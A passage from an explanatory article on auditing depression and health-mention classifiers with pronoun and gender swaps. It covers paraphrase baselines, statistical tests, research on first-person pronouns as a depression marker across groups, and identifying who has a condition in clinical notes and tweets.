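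A model with 70 billion parameters gave a different result. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The Jensen-Shannon divergence was also higher after the swap (0.041 against 0.032, p = 0.016). Most of this model's changed answers still look like ordinary instability, but the gender swap seems to have a small additional effect. The larger model was about twice as stable as the smaller one, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The smaller model may have had a similar effect that was hidden by its greater instability.

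Instability varies widely between models, so an auditor has to measure the baseline for the tool being tested. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), three leading models departed from their usual decision in 3% of trials when given the same ethical case again. Paraphrasing the case raised the rate to less than 9%, an increase that was not statistically significant. A gender swap that flipped 15% of answers would stand out against that baseline, though it was unremarkable for the 8-billion-parameter model.

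### MedPerturb with and without a baseline

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, reported that language models react more than clinicians to a patient's gender and style of writing. They used a language model to edit each of 100 cancer summaries and online health questions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "sort of", or adding colourful ones such as "wow". They did not include a paraphrase as a control. Four language models and a group of medical students then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed further resources such as a test.

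Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is high when the original answer is a good guide to the answer after the edit. If $p_{ab}$ is the share of cases with answer $a$ before the edit and $b$ after it, and $p_{a\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot b}$ are the overall shares of those answers, then

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab} \log \frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\, p_{\cdot b}}$$

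The medical students had higher mutual information than the models in nearly all comparisons. But mutual information also depends on how evenly the answers are split between "yes" and "no". With natural logarithms, someone who never changes an answer scores 0.69 if they say "yes" to half the cases, but only 0.06 if they say "yes" to 99 out of 100. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended further resources, while the students' answers were less one-sided. The models would therefore have scored lower on those questions even if no edit had ever changed their answers.

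Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and added matched paraphrases. They used mutual information, flip rate, Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between yes-or-no answers before and after the edit:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00} - p_{10}\,p_{01}}{\sqrt{p_{1\cdot}\,p_{0\cdot}\,p_{\cdot 1}\,p_{\cdot 0}}}$$

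Four edits, three questions, five metrics and two models make 120 tests. Because some tests will look significant by chance, Yang and colleagues divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by 12, the number of combinations of edit and question, which lowered it to about 0.004.

Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. The largest effect was on the question about managing at home, where colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model. At this significance level, chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results across the 120 tests, so the effect of colourful language is probably real. The results may somewhat overstate it, because some paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the colourful rewrites did.

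The choice of control had a large effect on these results. When Yang and colleagues merely put an irrelevant sentence about a family member in front of each case, colourful language flipped 26 percentage points more answers than this control, and uncertain language also had significant effects. Repeating the unchanged question was a weaker control still. The experiment had 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 of them the edit changed the answers more than repetition did. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant against the paraphrase. They included two effects of the gender swap on the larger model. (The tests also used different statistics, so the choice of control may not explain the whole difference.)

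The re-analysis gives good reason to doubt that the flips after gender edits were caused by the change in gender. It can't rule out a small gender effect, because there were only 100 cases and some answers were so lopsided that they were unlikely to flip. It also leaves open whether clinicians would be more stable than models under the same paraphrases, since no clinician read them.

### A gender effect that the flip rate almost missed

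A method that rules out most findings might be too strict. To check for this, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in the same medical cases and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after paraphrasing. Adding a year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer, as it should.

A more demanding test used *Bias in Bios*, a set of professional biographies. Two Qwen models had to decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues then swapped the gender and measured the change in the log-odds of "professor". The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse", so they are zero when both are equally likely. The model for the change in biography $i$ is

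$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the gender swap does not explain. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.5 for both models, and chance could not plausibly account for it. Turning a man into a woman would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

Very few predictions flipped, because most biographies were far from the threshold. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 was small by comparison. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more predictions than the paraphrase. For the smaller model, the excess was not significant on a separate set of 1,724 biographies, although the shift in the log-odds was as clear as before. An auditor who looked only at flips could have missed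 a consistent gender bias.

Simulations by Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They took a model's real log-odds and added random noise to imitate a paraphrase, then added noise plus an extra disturbance to imitate an edit with a real effect. Tests based on Jensen-Shannon or Kullback-Leibler divergence detected a moderate effect almost every time in some conditions, while tests based on flip rate, mutual information or phi detected it hardly more often than they would have reported an effect when there was none. However, the simulation may underestimate how well the flip rate works, because it drew each answer at random according to its probability, which adds noise that a screening classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't.

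For the divergences, the auditor subtracts the paraphrase's value from the swap's for each text, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. A flip rate is one number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew texts at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until they had a new dataset of the same size, and recalculated the difference between the two flip rates. They did this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of the new datasets in which the swap caused no more flips than the paraphrase. Each text's swap and paraphrase have to stay together when texts are drawn, since a borderline text is likely to flip under both.

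A regression needs more care in a pronoun-swap check than it did with the biographies. Half of the biographies were changed from man to woman and half from woman to man, so any general effect of editing a text largely cancelled out. A check that always changes the third person to the first lacks this balance, so the auditor can subtract the average shift caused by paraphrasing, or add texts that start in the first person and change to the third.

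### What the baseline leaves open

If pronoun swaps change predictions no more often than the baseline, that doesn't prove the tool is fair. The sample may be too small, or the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Even "fairly intense" and "somewhat intense" differ slightly, and any real change of meaning raises the baseline and makes the effect of the pronoun swap look smaller by comparison. To support a claim that the swap makes no important difference, the auditor would have to say beforehand how large a difference would matter and then show that the data exclude a difference that large.

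Tests that ignore the direction of changes can miss a consistent shift towards one group. Yang and colleagues also re-examined *DiscrimEval*, a set of 70 decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes they tested had a significant effect compared with paraphrasing. But the tests compared only the amount of change, so a paraphrase that moved scores equally far in random directions would have hidden such a shift.

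Comparison with ordinary instability is also an easy test for a very unstable tool to pass. If 14% of diagnoses change after a harmless rewording, the tool is unreliable for everyone, and finding that a gender swap does no worse offers little reassurance. The instability may also affect some groups more than others. If notes about women tend to score closer to the threshold than notes about men, the same small shift in score will flip more of the women's results.

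Exceeding the baseline, however, doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, because the comparison measures whether the tool is sensitive to the swap, not whether it should be. Gender is relevant to some diagnoses, and Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BELIEFSIM*, point out that flips after a demographic swap may reflect real differences between groups. A classifier might also have good reason to treat a patient's own statement differently from someone else's report, and testing more paraphrases can't show whether it does.

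### A worked example with 1,000 texts

Suppose an auditor tests a depression classifier on 1,000 third-person texts, each about a different person. The classifier flags 300 of the originals. The auditor then runs a first-person version and a matched third-person paraphrase of every text, with these invented results:

| | Pronoun swap | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only after the edit | 90 | 52 |
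| Flagged only before the edit | 30 | 48 |
| Flip rate | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Net shift | +6.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Texts flagged after the edit | 360 | 304 |

The pronoun swap and the paraphrase flip predictions at similar rates, but the flips differ in direction. Three-quarters of the flips after the swap are from unflagged to flagged, a net increase of 60 flags. The flips after paraphrasing are almost evenly balanced, with a net increase of 4. An auditor who compared only the flip rates might therefore attribute the swap's effect to ordinary instability.

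Conditional rates would have obscured the net change in flags. After the swap, 90 of the 700 unflagged texts flip upwards (12.9%) and 30 of the 300 flagged texts flip downwards (10.0%), which looks nearly balanced although the number of flags rises by 60. After paraphrasing, the rates are 7.4% and 16.0%, which looks lopsided although the number of flags barely changes. These rates measure how secure a result is for someone who already has it.

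McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether flips are balanced. It ignores the texts that keep their class and asks whether the others are equally likely to flip in either direction. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{01} - n_{10})^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

This gives $(90 - 30)^2 / 120 = 30$ for the pronoun swap and $(52 - 48)^2 / 100 = 0.16$ for the paraphrase. If flips in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of audits, reach 30 or more in fewer than one in ten million, and reach 0.16 or more in about 69%.

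One significant result and one non-significant result don't by themselves show that the swap and the paraphrase differ. To compare them, the auditor should apply the test directly to the first-person versions and the paraphrases. The classifier flags 360 of the first-person versions and 304 of the paraphrases, a difference of 56. The two edited versions of a text get different classes only if exactly one of the edits flipped it, so the classes can differ for at most 220 texts. The statistic is at least $56^2 / 220$, or about 14.3, so the swap raises the number of flags more than the paraphrase does.

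The calculation assumes that the texts are independent. If the 1,000 texts were ten notes on each of 100 patients, flips would tend to cluster by patient, and the statistic would overstate the strength of the evidence.

McNemar's test also can't identify the cause of the 60 additional flags. Comparing texts about women with texts about men would help. If there are 500 of each and the swap adds about 30 flags in each group, the loss of "she" as a gender cue is unlikely to be the main reason. If nearly all 60 come from the texts about women, gender is a much more likely cause, although the auditor should still check whether more of those texts scored near the threshold before the swap. The test doesn't show which version the classifier got right, either. The 90 people flagged only in the first-person version may be false alarms, or they may be ill people whom the classifier missed in the third-person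 version.

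## First-person words as a sign of depression

A classifier that flags more texts after "she" becomes "I" may be responding to a real sign of illness. On average, people with more depressive symptoms use "I", "me" and similar words slightly more often than other people. Researchers usually measure this with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to a category such as first-person singular pronouns. A model trained on texts by depressed and healthy people could learn the same pattern without its developers intending it to.

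### Why depression might make people say "I" more

The usual explanation is self-focused attention, or attention to one's own thoughts and feelings rather than to the outside world. Brockmeyer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2015), in *Me, myself, and I*, trace the theory back to the 1970s. The theory holds that people who focus on themselves compare how things are with how they want them to be. If reality falls short, they feel bad and try to close the gap. Those who can neither close it nor stop comparing dwell on themselves after bad events but not after good ones, criticise themselves more and become more depressed. If people's words reflect what they attend to, these people should also say "I" more often.

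Some experiments support the link between self-focus and first-person words. Psychologists have made people more self-focused, for instance by putting a mirror in front of them, and used the rate of first-person words to check that this had worked. Others had people write essays containing first-person words, which made the writers more self-focused.

Self-focus may not be specific to depression. It also accompanies anxiety, and Brockmeyer and colleagues suggest that the preoccupation with weight and body shape in eating disorders is another form of self-focus.

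### How strong the link is

*A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people. The overall correlation was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many of the results were unpublished, and these were no weaker than the published ones, so selective publication probably doesn't explain the link.

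In *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, Tackman and colleagues (2019) pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in the United States and Germany for a preregistered analysis. They found a correlation of 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) between depression and the use of first-person singular pronouns, with little difference between men and women. The correlation held for "I" and "me" but not for possessives such as "my", and it was absent when people communicated about impersonal matters.

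Tackman and colleagues then asked whether "I" is a marker of depression or of negative emotionality, a general tendency to feel distressed. The link between "I" and depression shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, but controlling for depression did not shrink the link between "I" and negative emotionality in the same way. A classifier that relies on "I" may therefore be picking out people who are easily upset, many of whom aren't depressed.

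With a correlation of 0.10, one person's use of "I" is a very weak guide to how depressed they are. Differences in the use of "I" account for about 1% of the variation in depression scores, since 0.10² = 0.01. If both measures follow a bell curve, then out of 100 people who say "I" more than average, about 53 have more depressive symptoms than average and 47 have fewer. If a tool flagged the 10% of people who say "I" most to find the 10% who are most depressed, about 13% of the flagged people would be in the most depressed group, compared with 10% if the tool picked people at random. Its sensitivity would also be about 13%, so it would miss about 87% of the most depressed group.

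A cue this weak can still help a classifier that combines it with many others. It should rarely determine the prediction by itself unless the score is close to the threshold.

### Sad stories, happy stories and patients

The link also depends on what people are writing about. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. Students with more depressive symptoms used more first-person words in the sad stories (a correlation of 0.15), but the link was not significant in the happy stories (−0.05).

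The topic of the story affected the use of first-person words more than the symptoms did. First-person words made up 10.5% of the sad stories and 8.3% of the happy ones, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. Within the sad stories, a student whose symptoms were one standard deviation above average would be expected to use only about 0.6 percentage points more first-person words than the average student. A classifier that counted "I" without adjusting for the topic would mostly detect sad stories.

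In *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder*, Himmelstein and colleagues (2018) compared 45 adults with major depression with healthy people. The depressed adults used "I" more than the healthy people did when recalling bad memories and less when recalling good ones.

Brockmeyer and colleagues got less consistent results. In their first study, 25 women in hospital with anorexia wrote about one of the saddest and one of the happiest moments of their lives. Use of first-person words in the sad stories correlated with depressive symptoms (0.46) and anxiety (0.55), but in the happy stories both correlations were close to zero. The second study used interviews instead of essays, and among 29 healthy people the correlation with depressive symptoms was 0.58 for sad memories. Use of "I" also correlated with brooding, which is passive dwelling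 on how things ought to be, but not with deliberate reflection on one's problems.

None of this replicated in the 59 depressed patients in the second study. Their correlation between "I" and depressive symptoms was −0.03 for sad memories and 0.18 for happy ones, neither significant. Brockmeyer and colleagues suggest that self-focus may matter more in mild and moderate depression than in severe illness, or that the questionnaire may not distinguish well between severely ill people. The sample may also have been too small. With 59 people, a correlation of −0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.29 to 0.23, which includes the 0.10 that Tackman and colleagues found.

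For screening, the difference between patients and healthy people matters more than differences among patients. Brockmeyer and colleagues found that when patients with non-chronic depression talked about sad memories, 8.9% of their words were first-person singular pronouns, compared with 6.9% for healthy people. The difference was 0.64 standard deviations for sad memories and 0.36 for happy ones. Even for sad memories, the groups overlapped so much that a randomly chosen patient would use more first-person words than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 67% of the time. Patients who had been depressed for at least two years did not differ significantly from the healthy group, although the researchers were testing a theory that predicted they would be the most self-focused of all.

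### How people use "I"

A count of first-person pronouns treats "I won" and "I ruined everything" alike, whereas the numbers a language model uses to represent "I" (the word's embedding) also reflect the context. Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity*, tested whether this extra information helps. They collected messages that 94 people had sent to their therapists on an online platform, and used each week's messages to predict whether the person would score 10 or more on the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire.

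The measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. A model that used only the percentage of first-person words scored 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. A model that averaged the embeddings of "I", "me", "my", "myself" and "mine" scored 0.64, and one that used a general summary of the whole text scored 0.51.

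How people use "I" therefore seems more informative than how often they use it. But 0.64 is poor for a screening tool. The same people also supplied the training and test messages, so the models may have learned something about these individuals. The advantage over the general summary was no longer significant once Ren and colleagues retrained the whole language model for the task.

When a text didn't contain "I", Ren and colleagues added one at the beginning so that the model had an embedding to use. The added word wasn't evidence about the writer, but its embedding still carried information about the rest of the text. Because the embedding of "I" partly reflects the surrounding text, the model's success doesn't show that the pronoun itself was useful.

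Distress may sometimes make people say "I" less. Ren and colleagues cite a study of healthcare workers on Reddit, who used fewer first-person words during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers thought the workers were distancing themselves from traumatic events.

### Black and white Americans

Edwards and Holtzman concluded that the marker "appears to be useful across demographic lines". This fits their result for gender, but later research on race contradicts it. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) examined Facebook posts and responses to the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire from 868 Americans, half Black and half white, with the groups matched on age and gender.

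More severe depression was associated with more use of "I" among white participants but not among Black participants, who used "I" more than white participants regardless of their level of depression. Black participants' use of "I" varied about as much as white participants' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why it wasn't associated with depression. The questionnaire also seems unlikely to be the reason, since Rai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it measured depression equally well across racial groups.

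The differences went beyond pronouns. Five groups of negative words, including words about worthlessness and not belonging, also rose with depression only in white participants. Rai and colleagues then trained one model on each group's posts, using words, short phrases and topics, and tested both models on each group. These are the correlations between predicted and actual depression scores:

| Training data | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
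|---|---|---|
| Posts by white participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Posts by Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training the model on Black participants' posts didn't help at all, although both groups had written similar amounts. Training on more people from the group a model serves badly is the usual remedy for a gap like this, but the samples here were small for this kind of model. Rai told Penn Today that the models might need more data to learn patterns of depression in Black people.

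De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that the results may reflect Facebook more than Black people's language. Posts are public, and people who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness have extra reason to keep their distress private. De Freitas also pointed out that newer language models are trained on far more varied text than the model Rai and colleagues tried. Both objections are good reasons not to conclude that Black people's writing shows no signs of depression. But a tool that screens Facebook posts would still work worse for Black users if it relied on the same cues.

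If such a tool had learned from white users that more "I" means more depression, it would give healthy Black users higher scores because they say "I" more anyway, causing some false alarms. The cue also wouldn't help it find Black users who are depressed. Rai and colleagues reported correlations, not false alarms or missed cases, so an audit of errors by group would have to test these predictions.

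### Gender, age and language

Groups can differ in how often they say "I" even if the word indicates the same thing in each group, and gender seems to be an example. In *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*, Efe, Baldofski and colleagues (2024) analysed the messages of 6,962 children and young adults who had contacted a German crisis chat. First-person singular pronouns made up 11.7% of female users' words and 10.8% of male users' words. The figure was 11.8% for the 109 users whom counsellors recorded as "diverse", mostly because they were non-binary or unsure of their gender.

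Each additional percentage point of first-person words was associated with 5% higher odds that a counsellor had noted psychiatric symptoms. The correlation with depression alone was 0.08, close to the figure from Tackman and colleagues, although the symptoms were counsellors' impressions from a chat rather than diagnoses. A tool that used this relationship but ignored gender would give a typical female user 4% to 5% higher odds of symptoms than a typical male user, from the difference in pronouns alone. Some of that may be justified, because the female users had symptoms more often. Efe and colleagues did not test whether the link between "I" and symptoms was stronger for one gender, but Edwards and Holtzman found no such difference and Tackman and colleagues found little evidence of one.

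Use of "I" varies with age and status as well as gender. Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues report in *The story of "I" tracking* that younger people and people of lower status say it more. A classifier could therefore give a teenager a higher score than a pensioner with the same symptoms.

The link between first-person words and depression may not hold in other languages. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, predicted the depression scores of 789 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, from 117 features of their posts. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual scores, but it did not use the first-person singular. Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because depressed users often leave out the subject of a sentence, and because Chinese speakers sometimes use "I" to express closeness to the person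 they are addressing rather than to refer to themselves. The model might also have left out "I" because other features already contained the same information.

Turkish speakers often leave out the pronoun too, because the verb ending shows who is meant. In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, Albayrak, Aslan Genç and colleagues (2026) asked 445 young psychiatric patients to complete 24 sentences, and counted first-person verb endings as well as pronouns. As expected, this measure was higher when the patients wrote about themselves (18.7%) than when they wrote about their families (14.3%), but its correlation with depressive symptoms was −0.01. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.14 or more, so it can't rule out a link as weak as the one in English. The task may also have hidden a link, because many of the sentence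 openings already determined who the sentence was about.

A tool that responds to "I" may therefore be using real information about depression in white English speakers who write about painful experiences, but little or none about depression in other people. A pronoun swap won't reveal this inequality. If a classifier raises the score by the same amount for every "I", the swap will raise scores equally for Black and white patients whose notes have the same wording. The flip rates will also match if each group has the same number of texts near the threshold. The tool will then appear fair even though "I" helps it find ill people in only one group.

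### Changing the word without changing the person

All these studies concern words that people chose for themselves. In a pronoun swap, the auditor chooses them. Let $D = 1$ mean that a person is depressed, and let $R$ be the percentage of first-person words in a text. The studies estimate

$$P(D = 1 \mid R = r)$$

which is the probability of depression among people who naturally write with a rate of $r$. In English, this seems to rise slightly as $r$ increases. The auditor instead sets the rate to $r$ by editing the text, which researchers in causal inference write as $\text{do}(R = r)$. Since editing a text can't make its subject ill or well,

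$$P(D = 1 \mid \text{do}(R = r)) = P(D = 1)$$

for every $r$. A thermometer works the same way: a high reading is a sign of fever, but holding the thermometer under a hot tap doesn't give anyone a fever. The experiments in which writing with "I" made people more self-focused don't change this, because the patient isn't the one doing the rewriting.

Changing the pronouns doesn't change how likely the woman who has stopped seeing her friends is to be depressed, so a changed prediction is no evidence that she is ill. If the classifier is wrong about the third-person version, it may have treated the absence of "I" as a sign of good health. A nurse's note about a patient rarely contains "I" because the nurse wrote it, so the word's absence doesn't show how self-focused the patient is.

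The edit is also far larger than the natural difference between depressed and healthy people. Rewriting the note about Anna Reed raised its share of first-person words from 0% to 26%. In the sad interviews, the gap between non-chronically depressed patients and healthy people was 2 percentage points.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Imagine a model that predicts questionnaire scores from the rate of first-person words alone, based on a correlation of 0.10. In the sad stories that Tuck and colleagues collected, the rate averaged 10.5% with a standard deviation of 3.94 points. In the sample that Rai and colleagues studied, questionnaire scores averaged 7.4 out of 27 with a standard deviation of 6.25. The model would then add

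$$0.10 \times \frac{6.25}{3.94} \approx 0.16$$

questionnaire points for every percentage point of first-person words. It would predict a score of about 5.7 for Anna's original note and 9.9 for the rewritten one, just short of the usual cut-off of 10. Even a model that gave "I" no more weight than the research supports could therefore produce many flips, because the edit takes it well outside the range of what people normally write. A high flip rate doesn't prove that the model gives "I" too much weight.

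A flip also does not prove that the model was responding to the clinical marker, since the swap changes the grammar and apparent genre of the text too. The auditor can investigate this by changing the number of first-person words while keeping the text in the first person. "I can't sleep, I can't eat and I feel worthless" has three in ten words, and "I can't sleep or eat and feel worthless" has one in eight. If the first sentence scores clearly higher, the classifier is probably sensitive to the rate. If the two score about the same but both score higher than the third-person version, the classifier is more likely reacting to grammatical person or genre. The auditor would need several such pairs, along with paraphrases as a control, because repetition also changes the style.

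The marker's limits suggest two more tests. An auditor can swap pronouns in happy texts, where Tuck and colleagues found no link between first-person words and depression, and in sentences whose only pronouns are possessive, such as "Her hands shake and her appetite has gone". There is little research to support a higher score when "her hands" becomes "my hands". If the score rises as much as it does when "she" becomes "I" in a sad text, the developers can't justify the increase with the evidence on depression.

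## Whether the text is about the writer or someone else

For some tools, the prediction should change after a pronoun swap. "I have panic attacks" describes the writer's health, while "He has panic attacks" describes someone else's. A tool for finding writers who may be ill should flag only the first-person version, but a tool for detecting illness in the person described should flag both.

| Question the tool answers | "He has panic attacks" | "I have panic attacks" |
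|---|---|---|
| Might the writer have panic disorder? | Don't flag | Flag |
| Might the person described have panic disorder? | Flag | Flag |

"Don't flag" doesn't mean that the writer is well, only that this text gives no reason to assess them.

A tool's training labels usually determine whose health it predicts. Most of the depression classifiers that Arias de la Torre and colleagues reviewed were trained on data from people who had filled in a questionnaire about themselves, so they predict depression in the writer or speaker. A hospital that runs one of them on nurses' notes wants a prediction about the patient, which the developers never trained the tool to make.

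Some tools should flag a condition only when the text says that someone other than the writer has it. *Using Longitudinal Twitter Data for Digital Epidemiology of Childhood Health Outcomes* presents a classifier for detecting Twitter users who report having a child with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism, delayed speech or asthma. It should flag "My son has ADHD" but not "I have ADHD", so changing the first text into the second should remove the flag. An auditor needs to know whose condition a tool is meant to detect to tell whether a changed prediction is an error.

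### Invariance tests and directional tests

The top row of the table shows an asymmetric counterfactual, a pair whose correct answers differ. Garg and colleagues warn that forcing the predictions to match in such pairs can harm the more vulnerable group. In the panic example, a tool that treated both versions alike would either miss people who report their own attacks or flag everyone who mentions someone else's.

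Training can introduce the same mistake. Garg and colleagues tested a remedy called counterfactual augmentation, which adds edited texts to the training data and gives each the same label as its original. If developers did this with pronoun swaps in a tool that screens writers, "I have panic attacks" would get the same label as "He has panic attacks", which would train the tool not to flag it. Another remedy, blindness, replaces all identity words with one placeholder. If that placeholder replaced both "he" and "I", the tool could no longer distinguish writers describing their own illness from writers describing someone else's.

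Asymmetric pairs are still useful if the auditor expects the right result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the edit shouldn't change the prediction. For instance, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change whether a program rates the tweet as positive or negative. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the prediction a certain way. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet, for example, shouldn't make the rating more positive.

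Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for the third-person text, $f(x')$ its score for the first-person version, and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. The invariance test requires

$$\hat{y}(x') = \hat{y}(x)$$

while a directional test for a tool that screens writers requires

$$f(x') \ge f(x) - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. (In their tests of sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.1.)

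The invented note about the woman who has stopped seeing her friends fails the invariance test because its class changes, but passes the directional test because its score rises from 0.44 to 0.57. The directional test is lenient, because a tool that scored both versions 0.10 would pass it and still miss an ill writer. A stricter version requires "don't flag" for the third-person text and "flag" for the first-person one.

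Both kinds of test require deciding which answer is correct. Classifiers don't automatically learn to separate the writer from other people. Ribeiro and colleagues gave five sentiment classifiers sentences like "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", in which the writer's own opinion should decide the rating. The classifiers' error rates on these sentences ranged from 30% to 68%. Today's large language models would probably do far better than these 2019 classifiers, but many screening tools are still small classifiers trained on a single dataset.

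### Who is ill in a clinical note

Most symptoms in a clinical note belong to the patient, but notes also record the illnesses of relatives. Some clinical software therefore has a separate step for finding the experiencer of each condition. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007), in *ConText*, did this for emergency department reports with a few rules:

1. Attribute every condition to the patient by default.
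2. Look for words such as "father", "mother" and "aunt".
3. Attribute any condition between such a word and the end of the sentence to someone else.
4. Stop sooner at a word that points back to the patient, such as "patient", "his", "her" or "presents".

In "Mother has CHF and patient presents with chest pain", the rules attribute the congestive heart failure (CHF) to the mother and the chest pain to the patient.

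A pronoun swap can break rules like these. In "His mother has heart failure and his chest pain is worse", the second "his" stops the search, so the program attributes the chest pain to the patient. In "My mother has heart failure and my chest pain is worse", the search continues because "my" isn't on the list of words that refer to the patient. The program would attribute the chest pain to the mother, and the patient's main symptom would be missing from the record. A screening tool's prediction might then change for a reason unrelated to gender or health if the tool relied on this step.

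Other people's illnesses are rare in clinical notes, which makes it hard to measure how well such programs work. In 90 test reports, a physician marked 1,620 conditions, of which only 8 belonged to someone other than the patient. ConText found 4 of the 8 and raised no false alarms. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds runs from 22% to 78%. According to *SIFR annotator*, a French version did better, scoring between 79.2% and 90.9% on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

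Newer systems often treat the experiencer as one of several labels for each medical problem. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of language models on clinical text, includes a task with six labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical and "not associated with patient". *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) reports that 131 of the 12,592 labelled problems in the dataset behind the task, or about 1%, belonged to someone else. A program that attributed every problem to the patient would therefore identify the right person 99% of the time. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice that the program had never recognised a relative's illness.

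Recent systems can still mistake a relative's illness for the patient's. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a language model that answers questions about hospital records using a graph of each patient's conditions. The graph didn't record who had each condition, so it listed relatives' illnesses as the patient's. After the developers added this information, accuracy on questions about family history rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. The reported percentages imply only about three more correct answers out of 30, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

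A correct swap of a clinical note usually calls for an invariance test, because the note is still about the same patient and the tool is still meant to answer the same question about them. An invariance test doesn't suit a faulty rewrite that turns "her father had depression" into "I had depression", because the pair is then asymmetric.

### Self and other in social media posts

On social media, people write about their own health, their relatives' health and the health of celebrities. Karisani and Agichtein (2018), in *Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?*, collected 7,192 tweets containing the name of one of six conditions, including depression and Alzheimer's disease. Annotators sorted them into four classes:

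- **Self-mention:** the writer has the condition.
- **Other-mention:** someone else has it, as in "My grandpa has Alzheimer's".
- **Awareness:** the tweet is about the condition but not about a specific person who has it.
- **Non-health:** the tweet uses the word for something else, such as a shock that nearly caused a "heart attack".

For their experiments, Karisani and Agichtein merged self-mentions and other-mentions into one positive class. This makes sense for public health monitoring, where a case counts no matter who reports it. Changing "He has Alzheimer's" to "I have Alzheimer's" should then not change the prediction, whereas with the original four classes it should change the prediction from other-mention to self-mention. It should also change the prediction of a classifier trained on SELF2020, one of the datasets described in *Multi-task Learning for Personal Health Mention Detection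 on Social Media* (2022), because annotators labelled those tweets only for whether the writers disclosed something about their own health.

Classifiers can learn to tell who is ill when the labels require it. *Advanced topic modeling with large language models* used a classifier trained on tweets labelled for whether the writer has a family member with dementia. It found 97.9% of the tweets by such writers, and 94.6% of the tweets it selected were correctly identified.

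Even when the labels don't require the distinction, a classifier may use grammatical person, because people tend to write about some illnesses in themselves and others in someone else. In the data from Karisani and Agichtein, 37% of the tweets about depression were self-mentions and 3% were other-mentions. For Alzheimer's disease, the figures were 1% and 17%. Among tweets about a specific person who was ill, "I" was therefore associated with depression, and "he" or "my grandpa" with Alzheimer's. A model trained to tell the two conditions apart could use the pronouns without learning anything about either illness.

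### A symptom detector that ignored relevant changes

High accuracy on an ordinary test doesn't rule out such shortcuts. Van Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text*, studied classifiers that look for eight conditions, such as fever and influenza, in short messages. They used a language model to write 337 sets of nine variants, 3,033 texts in all. Within a set, the variants differ in one of four attributes:

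- whether the text contains evidence of the symptom, stated directly or implied
- whether the symptom occurred within the last 24 hours
- whether the person has recovered
- whether the writer is speculating or really suspects the symptom

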